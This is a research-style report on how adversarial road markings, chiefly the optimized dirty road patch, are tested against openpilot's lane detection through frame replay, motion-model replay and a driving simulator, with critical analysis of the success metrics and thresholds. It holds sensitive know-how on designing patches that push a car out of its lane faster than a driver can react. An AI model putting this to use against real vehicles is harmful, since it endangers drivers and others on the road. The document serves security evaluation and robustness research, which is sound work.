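# Testing attacks and defenses for lane detection: frame replay, driving simulators, scaled roads and real cars

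## How lane centering works and what a robustness claim says

Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers a car continuously to keep it in the middle of its lane. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo sell cars with it. The engineering society SAE International puts it at Level 2 on its driving automation scale, which means the car may steer but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

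Production systems mostly find the lane with a front camera, and the most capable ones use a neural network. Security researchers have designed road markings that make such networks detect a lane where there is none, or detect a straight lane as a curved one. Researchers have difficulty establishing how dangerous these markings are, because nobody can lawfully lay a misleading patch on a public road and wait for a car. They therefore test mainly with recorded video, driving simulators, paper roads in a laboratory, and real cars that receive faked data. Each method leaves out part of what happens on a road, so the same attack can look strong in one test and weak in another.

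### From camera frame to steering command

Researchers usually test openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai that runs on a dashcam-like device and steers many ordinary car models. They choose it because they can read its code and run its neural networks themselves, which they cannot do with Tesla Autopilot or GM Super Cruise.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the openpilot software of that period processed camera frames, at a rate of 20 a second. The software cropped each frame to the area that held the road surface ahead and passed a 512 by 256 pixel image to the lane detector, the neural network that turns a camera frame into lane-line positions. The detector also received 512 numbers that it had computed from the previous frame. Lane lines hardly change in a twentieth of a second, so reusing them steadied the output.

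The detector produces three lines: the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted driving path. Each line has 192 points spaced one meter apart, an uncertainty for each point and one confidence score for the whole line, which makes (192 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 1,155 numbers per frame. The software fits a third-degree polynomial to each line. It then computes the desired path as an average of the predicted path and the midline between the lane lines, weighted by confidence.

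A lateral controller works out the steering angle that will keep the car on this path. In these versions, openpilot used model predictive control, which predicts how the car would move under different steering inputs and picks the input that best fits the path. openpilot then sends steering changes to the car 100 times a second, each capped at 0.25°. A single misread frame therefore barely moves the car, and an attack has to work over many frames in a row.

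An error in the lane detector affects every later step in this chain. If a stain on the road makes both detected lines bend left, the fitted curves and the desired path bend left too. The controller can't correct the error because it has no other information about the road.

Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, sort lane detectors into four families. Segmentation networks classify every pixel by whether it lies on a lane line. Row-wise networks pick one pixel per image row for each line. Anchor-based networks start from straight candidate lines and predict how far to the side the real line lies. Curve-fitting networks, where Sato and Chen place openpilot, describe each line as a parametric curve. Reverse engineering of a Tesla Model S suggested that it uses segmentation, which is one reason a result on openpilot may not hold for a Tesla.

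### The attacks and the defenses

The dirty road patch is a printed patch placed on the road, with a stain-like pattern that an attacker optimizes to bend the detected lane. Sato and colleagues made theirs asphalt-colored and allowed only lighter gray stains on it. They kept the stains darker than the lane paint and redrew any lane line the patch covered, so that a human would still see the lane correctly. In the main tests, the patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long.

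A much cruder attack uses small stickers. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent placed white stickers in a straight row, less than 5 m long, on a stretch of road without lane lines, and Tesla Autopilot followed the row as a lane line. An attacker can also project a line of light onto the road and switch the projector off afterwards, which leaves nothing on the ground.

Ordinary road conditions can cause similar trouble without an attacker. On its *Limitations* page, comma.ai lists tar marks, shadows and road cracks among the conditions that can stop openpilot's steering from working as intended. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rendered 14 kinds of such natural disturbance in the driving simulator CARLA. Lane detectors' accuracy fell by 5.27% on average and by 7.20% under shadows, the worst kind. An attack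 test therefore needs a control run on the same road without the attack. Otherwise, a failure that a shadow would have caused anyway may be counted as a success for the attack.

Input filters defend a lane detector by altering each camera frame before it reaches the detector, for instance by blurring or JPEG compression, to destroy the attack pattern. Retraining adds attacked or otherwise misleading images to the detector's training data. Fusion compares the camera's lane lines with an independent source, such as a laser scanner (LiDAR) or a detailed stored map. Attack detection leaves the driving software unchanged and raises an alarm when the input looks manipulated.

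### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the researcher plays back a recorded drive with the patch pasted in and records the output of the detector or controller. The steering output does not affect later frames. In a closed-loop test, each steering command moves a real or simulated car and so changes the next frame.

Feedback can help or hinder the attacker. When a car has drifted 20 cm to the left, its camera shows the lane shifted to the right, and a working system steers back toward the center. But the drift also changes the angle from which the camera sees the rest of the patch, and an attacker who planned for that angle can keep pulling the car to the left.

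Open-loop tests tend to score the detector's output, while closed-loop tests tend to score how the car drives. A standard open-loop score is the share of lane-line points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the true position. Sato and Chen object that the 20-pixel threshold has no basis in driving. The score also gives equal weight to near and distant points, and to the car's own lane lines and the far line of the neighboring lane, though a lane-centering system depends far more on near points and its own lane. Sato and Chen compared such scores with the car's largest distance from the lane center in closed-loop runs, and concluded that recent gains on the conventional scores may even have made driving worse. They found no statistically significant relation between the scores and this distance under attack.

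Wang and colleagues found a similar gap elsewhere in automated driving. They showed that attacks causing more than 70% misdetections in one component can leave the complete system's behavior unchanged when tracking, planning and control also run. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites their work as a reason for closed-loop testing.

Two settings in the table below need defining. In motion-model replay, software warps recorded frames at each step to show what the camera would have seen if the car had followed the system's steering. In trace injection, researchers replace the lane detector's live output in a real car with output they recorded during an attack in a simulator.

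| Setting | Camera | Printed surface | Lane detector | Controller | Vehicle dynamics | Other safety functions | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop frame replay | Real, recorded | Digital image | Real | Real or missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Motion-model replay | Recorded, then warped | Digital image | Real | Real | Simulated | Missing | Missing |
| Driving simulator | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real | Simulated | Usually missing | Missing |
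| Scaled road, fixed camera | Real | Real, miniature | Real | Real, but moves nothing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Scaled road, robot car | Real | Real, miniature | Real | Often the robot's own | Real, but a robot's | Missing | Missing |
| Trace injection | Real, but bypassed | Missing | Replaced by recorded output | Real | Real | Real | Test driver who expects the attack |
| Real car, real marking | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Test driver who expects the attack |

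Only the last row of the table combines a full-size printed pattern with a full-size moving car. Sato and colleagues used four of the other settings but not this one, because openpilot would not engage below 28 mph on their Toyota Camry and they had no private track on which to lay patches. None of the settings in the table includes an unsuspecting driver, so researchers usually use a time limit instead.

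### What a claim has to specify

The best-known figure in this field is the dirty road patch's success rate of at least 97.5%. That claim can be checked only if it comes with the software version, road, speed, success criterion and time limit used in the test. Sato and colleagues tested openpilot 0.7.0, from December 2019, in 80 scenarios built from recorded Californian drives, half on highways and half on local roads. The simulated car drove at the speed limit, and an attack succeeded if it pushed the car sideways by a set distance within 2.5 s.

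An attack's success can depend on the version, even within one product. Patches that Sato and colleagues optimized against one of three openpilot models worked on the other two in 63% of cases on average. The design has since changed. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the company began in 2021 to ship driving models that make no reference to lane lines, and in 0.11 the network still predicts lane lines but the system only displays them. Bending the detected lane in that version would change the display but not the steering. The same patch might still mislead the new driving model in another way, but a test on 0.7.0 cannot show whether it does.

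The faster a car is moving, the less time a patch has to affect its steering. At 65 mph, a car covers 36 m in about 1.2 s, and openpilot processes about 25 frames in that time. At 28 mph, the same distance takes 2.9 s, or 58 frames. But a faster car also moves further sideways each second for the same heading error, so testers need to measure how speed affects an attack.

"Success" means different things in different studies. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) studies attackers who tamper with a detector's training data. Its success rate counts lane points within 20 pixels of a reference position in single images, with no driving involved. *AD²* (2026), a closed-loop simulator study, measures route completion, a penalty for infractions, a driving score and the distance from the lane center in meters. A 90% success rate on image points therefore doesn't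 correspond to a fixed rate of lane departures.

### Where 0.735 m and 0.285 m come from

For lane centering the natural outcome is lateral deviation, the sideways distance between the car's path and a reference. Sato and colleagues set their thresholds at the point where a centered car touches the lane line. With lane width $L$ and car width $C$, the free space on each side is

$$d = \frac{L - C}{2}.$$

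The test car is a Toyota RAV4, about 2.13 m wide including its mirrors. When centered, it has (3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 m of space on each side in a 3.6 m highway lane and (2.7 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.285 m in a 2.7 m local-road lane. An attack that pushes the car half a meter sideways therefore counts as a success on the local road but a failure on the highway.

These thresholds are low, and they depend on the assumed widths of the car and lane. The car's width includes the mirrors, so a car at the threshold has a mirror above the line while its tires are still inside the lane. Lanes 3.0 m wide would raise the local-road threshold by half, to 0.435 m. A car 1.9 m wide would have to move 0.85 m to reach the highway threshold.

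The formula also differs slightly from the measurement, because it assumes a car in the exact center of its lane, whereas Sato and colleagues measured deviation from the path the car would have taken without the attack. If that path already ran 0.2 m left of center, the car would reach the line after 0.535 m of deviation in a leftward attack and 0.935 m in a rightward one. Sato and Chen later measured from the lane center, which avoids the problem but also counts the car's ordinary wandering as deviation.

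### Where the 2.5 seconds come from

A lane-centering system relies on its driver to catch errors, so a slow drift that any driver would correct is not very dangerous. Sato and colleagues therefore required an attack to cause the deviation faster than an average driver can react. They took the reaction time from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 s to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 s to act on it, or 2.5 to 2.75 s in total. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 s. The researchers chose the lowest figure, 2.5 s, to avoid overstating the attack's effectiveness.

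However, the figure is for braking. The manual of the Georgia Department of Driver Services, *2.6 Controlling Speed*, has the same values and defines the second part as the time before the driver physically hits the brakes. Reaction times also vary widely between drivers. Teaching material from the University of Idaho puts brake reactions anywhere from under 1 s to 3.5 s. Sato and colleagues use an analogy to justify applying the figure to steering. In normal driving, a person steers with both hands and only stands by to brake. With lane centering on, they only stand by to steer, so they should react about as slowly. Sato and colleagues expect real drivers to be slower still, because people come to rely on the system.

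In a simulator experiment reported in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) tested how supervising drivers responded when a Level 2 system left its lane in a curve. The drivers' steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 s, well under 2.5 s, but none of the 32 drivers stayed in the lane.

The dispute matters little for the full-size dirty road patch, because the average successful attack took about 0.9 s and would succeed before even the faster drivers reacted. It matters more for weaker attacks. When Sato and colleagues cut the patch into eight separate pieces, the success rate was still 93.8%, but the average time rose to 1.28 s. With six pieces, the success rate was 76.3% and the average time was 1.63 s. Both times fall within the range in which drivers in the study by Paula and colleagues began to steer, so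 a stricter time limit could turn many of those successes into failures.

The designers of openpilot work with a much shorter time. On its *Safety* page, comma.ai requires that the car never change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. It translates the standards it follows into a limit of 0.9 s of maximum actuation for a 1 m deviation. A car within that limit can cross the 0.735 m threshold before a driver who needs 2.5 s reacts.

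Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, doubt that any fixed reaction time can separate safe from unsafe failures. When the car drifted more gently, drivers in their simulator responded later and their response times varied more. They prefer to look at how much time is left before the car would leave its lane when the driver takes over. For an attack test, that would mean reporting the car's whole path over time, so that readers can work out the result for a driver who needs one second or three.

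## Replaying recorded frames, with and without steering feedback

Plain replay, an open-loop test in which researchers paste an attack into a recorded drive, requires the fewest resources of any road-attack test. Researchers score the detected lines or requested steering angle, since the test does not produce a path for the car.

### Scoring a fixed recording

Plain replay needs only video, so researchers can quickly compare several detectors on the same frames. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) compared four detectors this way, one from each of the families described above. They took 30 one-second clips from TuSimple, a public lane-detection benchmark, and attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right. They measured accuracy with the usual 20-pixel threshold. They then let the same detectors steer a simulated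 car through 20 recorded highway drives, again with attacks to both sides, and counted how often the car moved 0.735 m in the attacker's direction within 2.5 s.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, dirty road patch | Accuracy, drawn line | Attack success with steering feedback, patch | Attack success with steering feedback, drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 94% | 51% | 78% | 78% | 90% |
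| SCNN (segmentation) | 89% | 58% | 72% | 78% | 58% |
| UltraFast (row-wise) | 87% | 36% | 58% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet (curve-fitting) | 72% | 53% | 68% | 48% | 30% |

LaneATT resisted the drawn line best in tests on fixed frames. But when the detectors steered the car, the same kind of line pushed LaneATT's car off course in 90% of cases, the highest rate of any detector. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack, yet its car was the hardest to push off course.

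UltraFast did badly against the drawn line in both tests, so Sato and Chen overstate the difference when they call the two sets of results completely opposite. The tests also used different recordings and patches of different widths, and PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines, which helps it on a straight highway. But accuracy can mislead on individual frames. In one attack to the left, SCNN scored 79% although its lines curved heavily, while PolyLaneNet scored 76% with lines roughly parallel to the real ones. A car following a bent line turns, while one following a slightly displaced parallel line keeps driving along the road.

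Open-loop tests also missed failures in other driving networks. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), tests on fixed datasets missed many safety violations that closed-loop tests found, although large errors on the datasets always led to severe violations in the closed loop. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two kinds of test in 50 random simulated scenarios. An open-loop result was acceptable if the network's average steering error stayed below 2.5°, and a closed-loop result was acceptable if the car stayed within about a meter of the lane center.

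These studies did not involve attackers. An attacker can aim for a very large error in just a few frames, and such an error may have no effect on the car.

### How far one misread frame moves the car

openpilot 0.7.0 sent the car five steering changes per camera frame. Because of the 0.25° cap on each change, the steering wheel could turn by at most 1.25° in the 50 ms before the next frame arrived, even if the controller asked for 90°. Sato and colleagues put the resulting sideways movement at no more than 0.3 mm at 45 mph.

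A kinematic bicycle model shows where such figures come from. The model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that they roll without slipping sideways. Let $v$ be the speed, $L$ the wheelbase, $\delta$ the angle of the front wheel, $\psi$ the car's heading relative to the lane and $y$ its sideways position. For small angles,

$$\dot\psi = \frac{v\,\delta}{L}, \qquad \dot y = v\,\psi .$$

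Suppose that an attack makes the controller ask for more left steering in every frame than the cap allows. The front wheel then turns at a constant rate $r$, so $\delta = rt$. Integrating twice gives

$$\psi = \frac{v\,r\,t^2}{2L}, \qquad y = \frac{v^2\,r\,t^3}{6L}.$$

The cap limits the steering wheel to 25° per second. With a steering ratio of about 15, the road wheels turn by up to 1.67° per second, so $r$ is about 0.029 rad/s. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), with the 2.65 m wheelbase that Sato and Chen give for the Toyota RAV4, the deviation after $t$ seconds is about $0.74\,t^3$ meters.

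After one frame, this formula gives 0.09 mm. The 0.3 mm figure matches a slightly different calculation, with the steering wheel at the full 1.25° for the whole 50 ms. Both distances are negligible. If the next frame is clean and the steering wheel immediately turns back, the car has a heading error of about 0.03° and drifts sideways by about 1 cm per second until the controller corrects it.

Under a sustained attack, however, the deviation grows with the cube of time. The car has moved 9 cm after half a second. It reaches the local-road threshold of 0.285 m after about 0.73 s, or 15 frames, and the highway threshold of 0.735 m after about 1.0 s, or 20 frames. It covers the second half of the 0.735 m in the last 0.2 s, so a driver watching the car's position sees little deviation until late.

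By then, the sideways acceleration $v^2 r t / L$ is about 4.4 m/s², nearly half of gravity. The formula doesn't include the limits of the tires, steering motor or controller. Tires can normally supply this acceleration on dry asphalt, but perhaps not on a slippery road. The steering motor must also be strong enough to hold the angle, and a controller that limits sideways acceleration would stop the turn earlier.

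They matter more at higher speeds. At 65 mph, the formula gives 0.735 m after 0.78 s, with a sideways acceleration of 7.2 m/s². In 0.9 s, it gives 0.54 m at 45 mph but 1.13 m at 65 mph. The current limit on comma.ai's *Safety* page is 1 m in that time. A replay test that models only the fixed cap can therefore let the car swerve harder on a highway than that limit permits.

The formula also predicts that the time to reach a given deviation falls with speed, in proportion to $v^{-2/3}$. An early version of the dirty road patch study, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), gives the times to reach a threshold of 0.745 m in three highway scenarios. Two of the scenarios used recorded drives, and the third, at 45 mph, used a simulator.

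| Speed | Time to leave the lane under attack | Shortest time by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 78 mph | 0.9 s | 0.69 s |
| 65 mph | 1.0 s | 0.78 s |
| 45 mph | 1.3 s | 1.00 s |

Each attack took about 1.3 times as long as the formula's minimum. Three runs with rounded times are weak evidence, but they fit the prediction that a faster car leaves its lane sooner, even though it spends less time over the patch.

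### Motion-model replay, step by step

Motion-model replay adds the missing steering feedback, and it needs only a single recorded drive along the road. For each frame $t$, the version by Sato and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. The software projects the recorded frame $I_t$ onto the road surface, which gives a bird's-eye view $V_t = \mathrm{BEV}(I_t)$.
2. It pastes the patch $P$ into this view, $\hat V_t = \Lambda(V_t, P)$. It knows how many pixels make up a meter and how far the recorded car has moved, so the patch stays at the same place on the road from frame to frame.
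3. A kinematic bicycle model computes the attacked car's state, meaning its position, heading and speed, from its previous state and the last steering command: $S^a_t = \mathrm{MM}(S^a_{t-1}, \tau_{t-1})$.
4. The software subtracts the recorded car's state $S^o_t$, and shifts and rotates the bird's-eye view by the difference.
5. It projects the result back into the camera's perspective and crops it to the area that the lane detector uses.
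6. openpilot receives this image $X^a_t$ and the car's state, and returns the next steering command $\tau_t$. The cycle then starts again with the next recorded frame.

As equations, the whole loop is

$$X^a_t = \mathrm{ROI}\big(\mathrm{BEV}^{-1}(T(\Lambda(V_t,P),\; S^a_t - S^o_t))\big),$$

$$\tau_t = \mathrm{ALC}(X^a_t, S^a_t), \qquad S^a_{t+1} = \mathrm{MM}(S^a_t, \tau_t) + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $T$ is the shift and rotation, ROI the crop, and ALC the lane-centering system. Both cars start in the same state, $S^a_1 = S^o_1$. The random term $\varepsilon_t$ comes in only during the design of a patch, where it keeps the pattern from depending on one exact path.

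Sato and colleagues developed this method mainly to design patches. An optimizer typically needs thousands of attempts, too many to test each one by driving a real car over the road. A driving simulator would need a detailed 3D model of the road and would slow down every attempt.

The optimizer can't compute gradients through openpilot's lateral controller, which is not differentiable, so it maximizes the bend of the desired driving path instead. In each round, it calculates how every pixel of the patch affects this bend in every frame, averages the results in the bird's-eye view, adjusts the pattern and replays the drive. It stops when the simulated car has moved far enough sideways.

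### Where the replayed frames can go wrong

Warping damages the image. A frame that Sato and colleagues shifted by 1 m and rotated by 10° has distorted parts and empty areas at its edges, but the cropped part that the detector receives is still complete. The highway threshold is only 0.735 m, so most of the runs that matter stay within this range.

The bird's-eye projection also treats the road as a flat plane, so anything that stands above it, such as a barrier or another car, smears when the view moves. Even for the road itself, Sato and Chen had to set up the projection by hand for each scenario because the camera's position and the slope of the ground differed.

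Companies that build driving systems use related methods and describe similar limits. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) presents a closed-loop test tool that transforms real recordings. It works only while the car stays near the recorded path, and it leaves visible artifacts. At comma.ai, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on frames warped using depth maps, as described in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. They typically kept the shift below 4 m to limit artifacts. The method also assumes that other road users don't react, and it must fill in areas hidden from the original camera. It doesn't account for how light reflects at a new angle, which is a major weakness at night.

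Goff and colleagues also found that their driving model learned to infer the right steering from the artifacts, which grow with distance from the recorded path. A detector trained only on real images could not have learned this, but it may still misread a warped frame. In an attack test, the warping increases as the attack begins to work, so some of the later errors could come from the warping rather than the patch. Researchers could check this by warping the same frames by the same amounts without the patch.

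Newer image synthesis methods can still have this problem. *FlexDrive* (2025) reports that the image quality of 3D scene reconstructions falls significantly once the view leaves the recorded path. In *ReCamDriving* (2025), three earlier methods became much less consistent as the sideways offset grew, and one often altered lane markings from view to view, while the paper's new method stayed stable. Errors in the markings are the worst kind for a lane attack test because they can imitate or erase the attack.

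comma.ai's own alternative is a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera frame from earlier frames and the car's movement. When Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways deviation of 0.5 m, the generated video showed a deviation, but a smaller one. They had trained the network to return the car to a known future position, which is useful for teaching recovery but could make an attack look weaker than it is. The network also worked with images of 128 by 256 pixels at 5 frames a second, probably too coarse for the stains on a patch.

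The bicycle model is another source of error because it leaves out mass, tire stiffness and air resistance. In their 2021 comparison, Sato and Chen also ran the replay without an attack. The simulated car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path in 5% of cases with PolyLaneNet, 20% with LaneATT, 25% with UltraFast and 30% with SCNN. They name errors in the motion model and uneven human driving among the causes. But all four detectors were tested with the same motion model and recordings, so much of the difference must come from the detectors, which their developers had trained on images from another dataset. A 78% attack success rate is less striking for a detector with which the car strays that far in 30% of drives without an attack.

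### The 80 scenarios

Sato and colleagues ran the main test of the dirty road patch on recordings from comma2k19, which contains more than 33 hours of human driving between San Jose and San Francisco in a 2017 RAV4. They picked 40 ten-second clips with no traffic close ahead and attacked each clip to the left and to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. The patch began 7 m in front of the car.

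They tried three settings for how strongly the optimizer suppressed bright stains. With the faintest stains, the attack succeeded in 78 of 80 scenarios (97.5%), after 0.903 s on average. With the two brighter settings, it succeeded in all 80, after an average of 0.887 s and 0.886 s.

The researchers designed a separate patch for each scenario, then tested it on the same recording and with the same replay method they had used to design it. The optimizer ran until the simulated car had moved far enough. The success rate therefore measures how often an attacker who knows the road and the software can find a pattern that works in the replay, not the share of passing cars that one patch would push out of their lane.

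The times look plausible next to the worked example. By the formula, a car needs at least 0.73 s to reach the local-road threshold at 45 mph and 0.78 s to reach the highway threshold at 65 mph. An average of 0.89 s suggests that the patches kept the steering close to its cap almost from the first frame. The result therefore depends heavily on the cap and the car model, because a real car that turned more slowly than the bicycle model would take longer to leave its lane.

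Sato and colleagues tested this dependence by adding random errors to the car's position every 10 ms. They based the size of the errors on earlier measurements, in which the bicycle model was off by about 8 cm per 100 ms, and tried errors of up to 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 cm per step. The car's path then differed from the path used to design the patches by 34 cm at the lowest level and 1 m at the highest. The same patches succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios at the three lower levels and in 95% at the highest.

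This is weaker support than it seems, because random errors partly cancel out, whereas a real car may turn less than the model predicts at every step. At the highest level, the random errors alone would also typically move the car about half a meter sideways in one second if the steering did not correct them, well above the local-road threshold of 0.285 m. The average success time fell from 0.87 s at the lowest level to 0.80 s at the two highest, as expected if the errors helped some cars across the line. A run with the same errors but no patch would show how often that happens.

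The test of starting positions is more convincing. Cars don't reach a patch exactly in the center of their lane, so Sato and colleagues started the replay from 27 positions, with nine spread from the left edge of the lane to the right at each of three distances from the patch. The attack succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases from the center, 93% or 94% from the far left, and 88% or 89% from the far right. The distance made almost no difference, though it varied by only 1 m.

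### Shorter patches and simpler attacks

Sato and colleagues also compared their patch with two simpler attacks. The first had the same lane-bending goal but optimized the pattern for a single frame, using random shifts and rotations of up to 5.8° to simulate the car's movement. They repeated this for each early frame that showed the whole patch and kept the best result. The second attack was a straight white line, 10 cm wide, drawn within the patch area. They spaced the possible endpoints 20 cm apart along the area's near and far edges, tried every line from one edge to the other, and kept the best.

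| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty road patch | 66.25% | 82.50% | 90.75% | 100% |
| Pattern optimized for a single frame | 0% | 8.75% | 21.25% | 50.00% |
| Drawn line | 2.50% | 13.75% | 31.25% | 53.75% |

(The 90.75% must contain a small error, since 72 successes in 80 trials make 90% and 73 make 91.25%.)

The single-frame pattern shows that plain replay can miss how an attack changes the later views. The pattern was designed to bend the lane in one view, from many angles, but at 12 m it never pushed the car far enough. Planning for the views that the attack itself causes raised the success rate from 0% to 66%. The comparison somewhat favors the full method, because the final test uses the same motion model that the researchers used to design the patches.

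A 12 m patch can work even though the car passes it before reaching the highway threshold. At 65 mph, the car covers the 7 m to the patch and the 12 m of its length in 0.65 s, but needs 0.78 s to reach the threshold. If the steering turns at its maximum rate for those 0.65 s, the car has moved 0.43 m sideways by the end of the patch and is drifting at about 2 m/s. It can then cross the line before the controller straightens it out, although the camera now sees a clean road.

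Drawn lines are a weak attack on openpilot 0.7.0, whose detector also uses information from earlier frames. But Sato and Chen found that a drawn line worked better than the dirty road patch on two detectors that process each frame separately, LaneATT (90% vs. 78%) and UltraFast (83% vs. 75%). They searched for the line without access to the detector's inner workings, while the patch required full access. A test that includes only the more sophisticated attack can therefore miss the one that is easier to carry out.

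### Scoring detectors by how the car drives

Motion-model replay can also rank detectors by the car's behavior. In 2022, Sato and Chen defined the end-to-end lateral deviation as the car's largest distance from the lane center during a closed-loop run:

$$\max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t| ,$$

where $L_t$ is the car's sideways position, $C_t$ that of the lane center, and $T_E$ the length of the run, which they set to 20 frames or one second. They computed it for 100 clips from comma2k19 and derived the lane center from the human drivers' paths, so a driver who kept to one side affects the score.

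Without an attack, the four detectors were nearly equal, with average deviations between 0.18 and 0.21 m. Under the dirty road patch, the average was 0.38 m for PolyLaneNet, 0.48 m for SCNN, 0.58 m for UltraFast and 0.72 m for LaneATT. The correlation between deviation and image accuracy ranged from −0.65 to −0.57 without an attack and from −0.27 to 0.08 under attack. A larger deviation means worse driving, so the negative correlations without an attack mean that driving was better in the clips where a detector was more accurate. They do not support Sato and Chen's conclusion that gains in accuracy may have made driving worse.

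The detector's errors predicted driving under attack only slightly better when measured in meters on the road instead of pixels in the image. Their average correlation with the end-to-end deviation was only 0.29, partly because distant points have large errors but little influence on the steering.

Replaying every clip throughout a detector's training takes too long, so Sato and Chen also designed a shortcut. It applies the detector's output for one frame, lets the simulated car follow the true lane center for the next few frames, and records the largest deviation. Under attack, this score had an average correlation of 0.95 with the score from full replay. But motion-model replay had already warped the frames scored under attack to match the attacked car's path, so the high correlation does not show that frames from a fixed recording would be enough.

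## Coupling openpilot to a driving simulator

Motion-model replay becomes unreliable when the car moves far from the recorded path, and it contains nothing for the car to hit. A driving simulator renders each camera frame from a 3D model of the road, so the car can drift any distance without distorting the image, and it can collide with a barrier or another vehicle. But researchers have to build the road and connect openpilot to the simulator.

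### The simulator bridge

Sato and colleagues used LGSVL, an open-source simulator that LG's American research laboratory built on the Unity game engine (Rong, Shin and colleagues, *LGSVL Simulator*, 2020). Unity's physics engine computes the car's movement, including the interaction between tires and road that the bicycle model leaves out.

LGSVL could already exchange data with two self-driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, but not with openpilot, which uses a different messaging system. Sato and colleagues therefore wrote a simulator bridge, software that passes simulated camera frames to the driving system and its steering commands back to the simulator. It works in a loop:

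1. LGSVL renders a camera frame, and openpilot receives it in place of a frame from its own camera driver.
2. The arrival of the frame triggers the lane detector, then the lateral controller, then the code that issues steering changes.
3. The bridge applies these steering changes to the simulated car.
4. The car moves, and LGSVL renders the next frame from its new position.

openpilot only steers in this setup. A separate controller works the gas and brake to hold a constant speed. This makes the runs easy to compare, but the car can't slow down before an obstacle, and the simulation includes neither automatic emergency braking nor a driver.

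### What happens to time

On a real device, a timer starts openpilot's steering loop every 10 ms. LGSVL could not render and send frames fast enough to keep up. If the timer had kept running, the loop would have completed too many steps per frame, making the attack look much stronger than it is. For example, if a frame took 200 ms to arrive instead of 50 ms, the loop would run 20 times on the previous frame, and the steering wheel could turn by 5° on a single misread frame instead of 1.25°.

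Sato and colleagues removed the timer and ran exactly five steering steps per frame. Each step controls the car for 10 ms of simulated time, so the five fill the 50 ms between frames. This preserves the order of the computations, the ratio of steering steps to frames and the cap of 0.25° per step. A slower computer makes the test take longer but doesn't change the car's path.

The method leaves out latency, however. A real car keeps moving while its camera captures a frame, the detector processes it and the steering motor responds, but no simulated time passes while openpilot computes. On a long patch, a delay of 0.1 s, or 2.9 m of travel at 65 mph, would mostly make the swerve start that much later. It would also postpone the correction after the patch ends. Delay can make ordinary lane centering less steady too, so without an attack the simulated car probably drives slightly better than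 a real one would.

The simulation also never drops frames, whereas a busy device can. Losing one frame during a sustained attack should matter little, because the controller's steering command usually already exceeds the cap, so the wheel keeps turning. Irregular gaps might affect the lane detector more, because it reuses numbers computed from the previous frame and the attacker designed the patch for a steady sequence. Researchers could test this by delaying or dropping frames.

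### Bringing the patch into the simulated world

A patch rarely looks the same to a camera as it does in the image file. The printer, the light and the camera all change its grays on a real road, and the scene's lighting and the rendering of the road surface can change them in a simulator. Sato and colleagues correct for this with a color mapping, which records the gray level the camera captures for each intended gray level. After designing the patch, they replace each pixel's gray with one that will appear as intended. They made a mapping for the simulator, applied it to the patch and imported the result into Unity.

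The simulated patch was 5.4 m wide and 70 m long, about twice as long as the longest patch in the replay tests. A car takes 2.4 s to cross it at 65 mph and 3.5 s at 45 mph, so the pattern could affect the detector throughout the swerve. The results cover only this length, so they do not show whether a 36 m patch would have been enough.

The simulated car ran openpilot 0.6.6 instead of the 0.7.0 used for the main replay results. Of the three versions attacked in replay, 0.6.6 was the hardest to fool. Patches designed for it succeeded in 90% of the 80 scenarios, while patches designed for 0.7.0 and 0.5.9 succeeded in all of them. The simulation therefore tested a much longer patch against a somewhat more resistant detector.

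Each run began 50 m or 100 m before the patch, at one of nine sideways positions. The outermost positions used 95% of the free space on either side of the car, putting it about 0.70 m off center in the highway lane and 0.27 m off center in the local-road lane. The patch was visible from all 18 starting positions.

### The barrier and the truck

In the highway scenario, a concrete barrier stood to the left of the lane. In the local-road scenario, a truck approached in the opposite lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (*Demo*, 2021) define success as a collision within 2.5 s, the reaction time used in the replay tests.

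| | Highway | Local road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65 mph | 45 mph |
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 2.7 m |
| Obstacle | Concrete barrier | Oncoming truck |
| Collisions | 100 of 100 runs | 100 of 100 runs |
| Average time to success | 0.97 s | 1.36 s |
| Average maximum deviation | 0.76 m | 0.55 m |

In their text, Sato and colleagues describe 10 repetitions from each of the 18 starting positions, or 180 runs per scenario, but their results table lists 100 runs. The success rate is 100% in both places.

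The runs were nearly identical, so their number matters less than it seems. On the highway, the maximum deviation had a standard deviation of only 5 mm. Both counts come from repeated drives over one patch on each of two simulated roads, so they show that the result is repeatable but provide little evidence about other roads.

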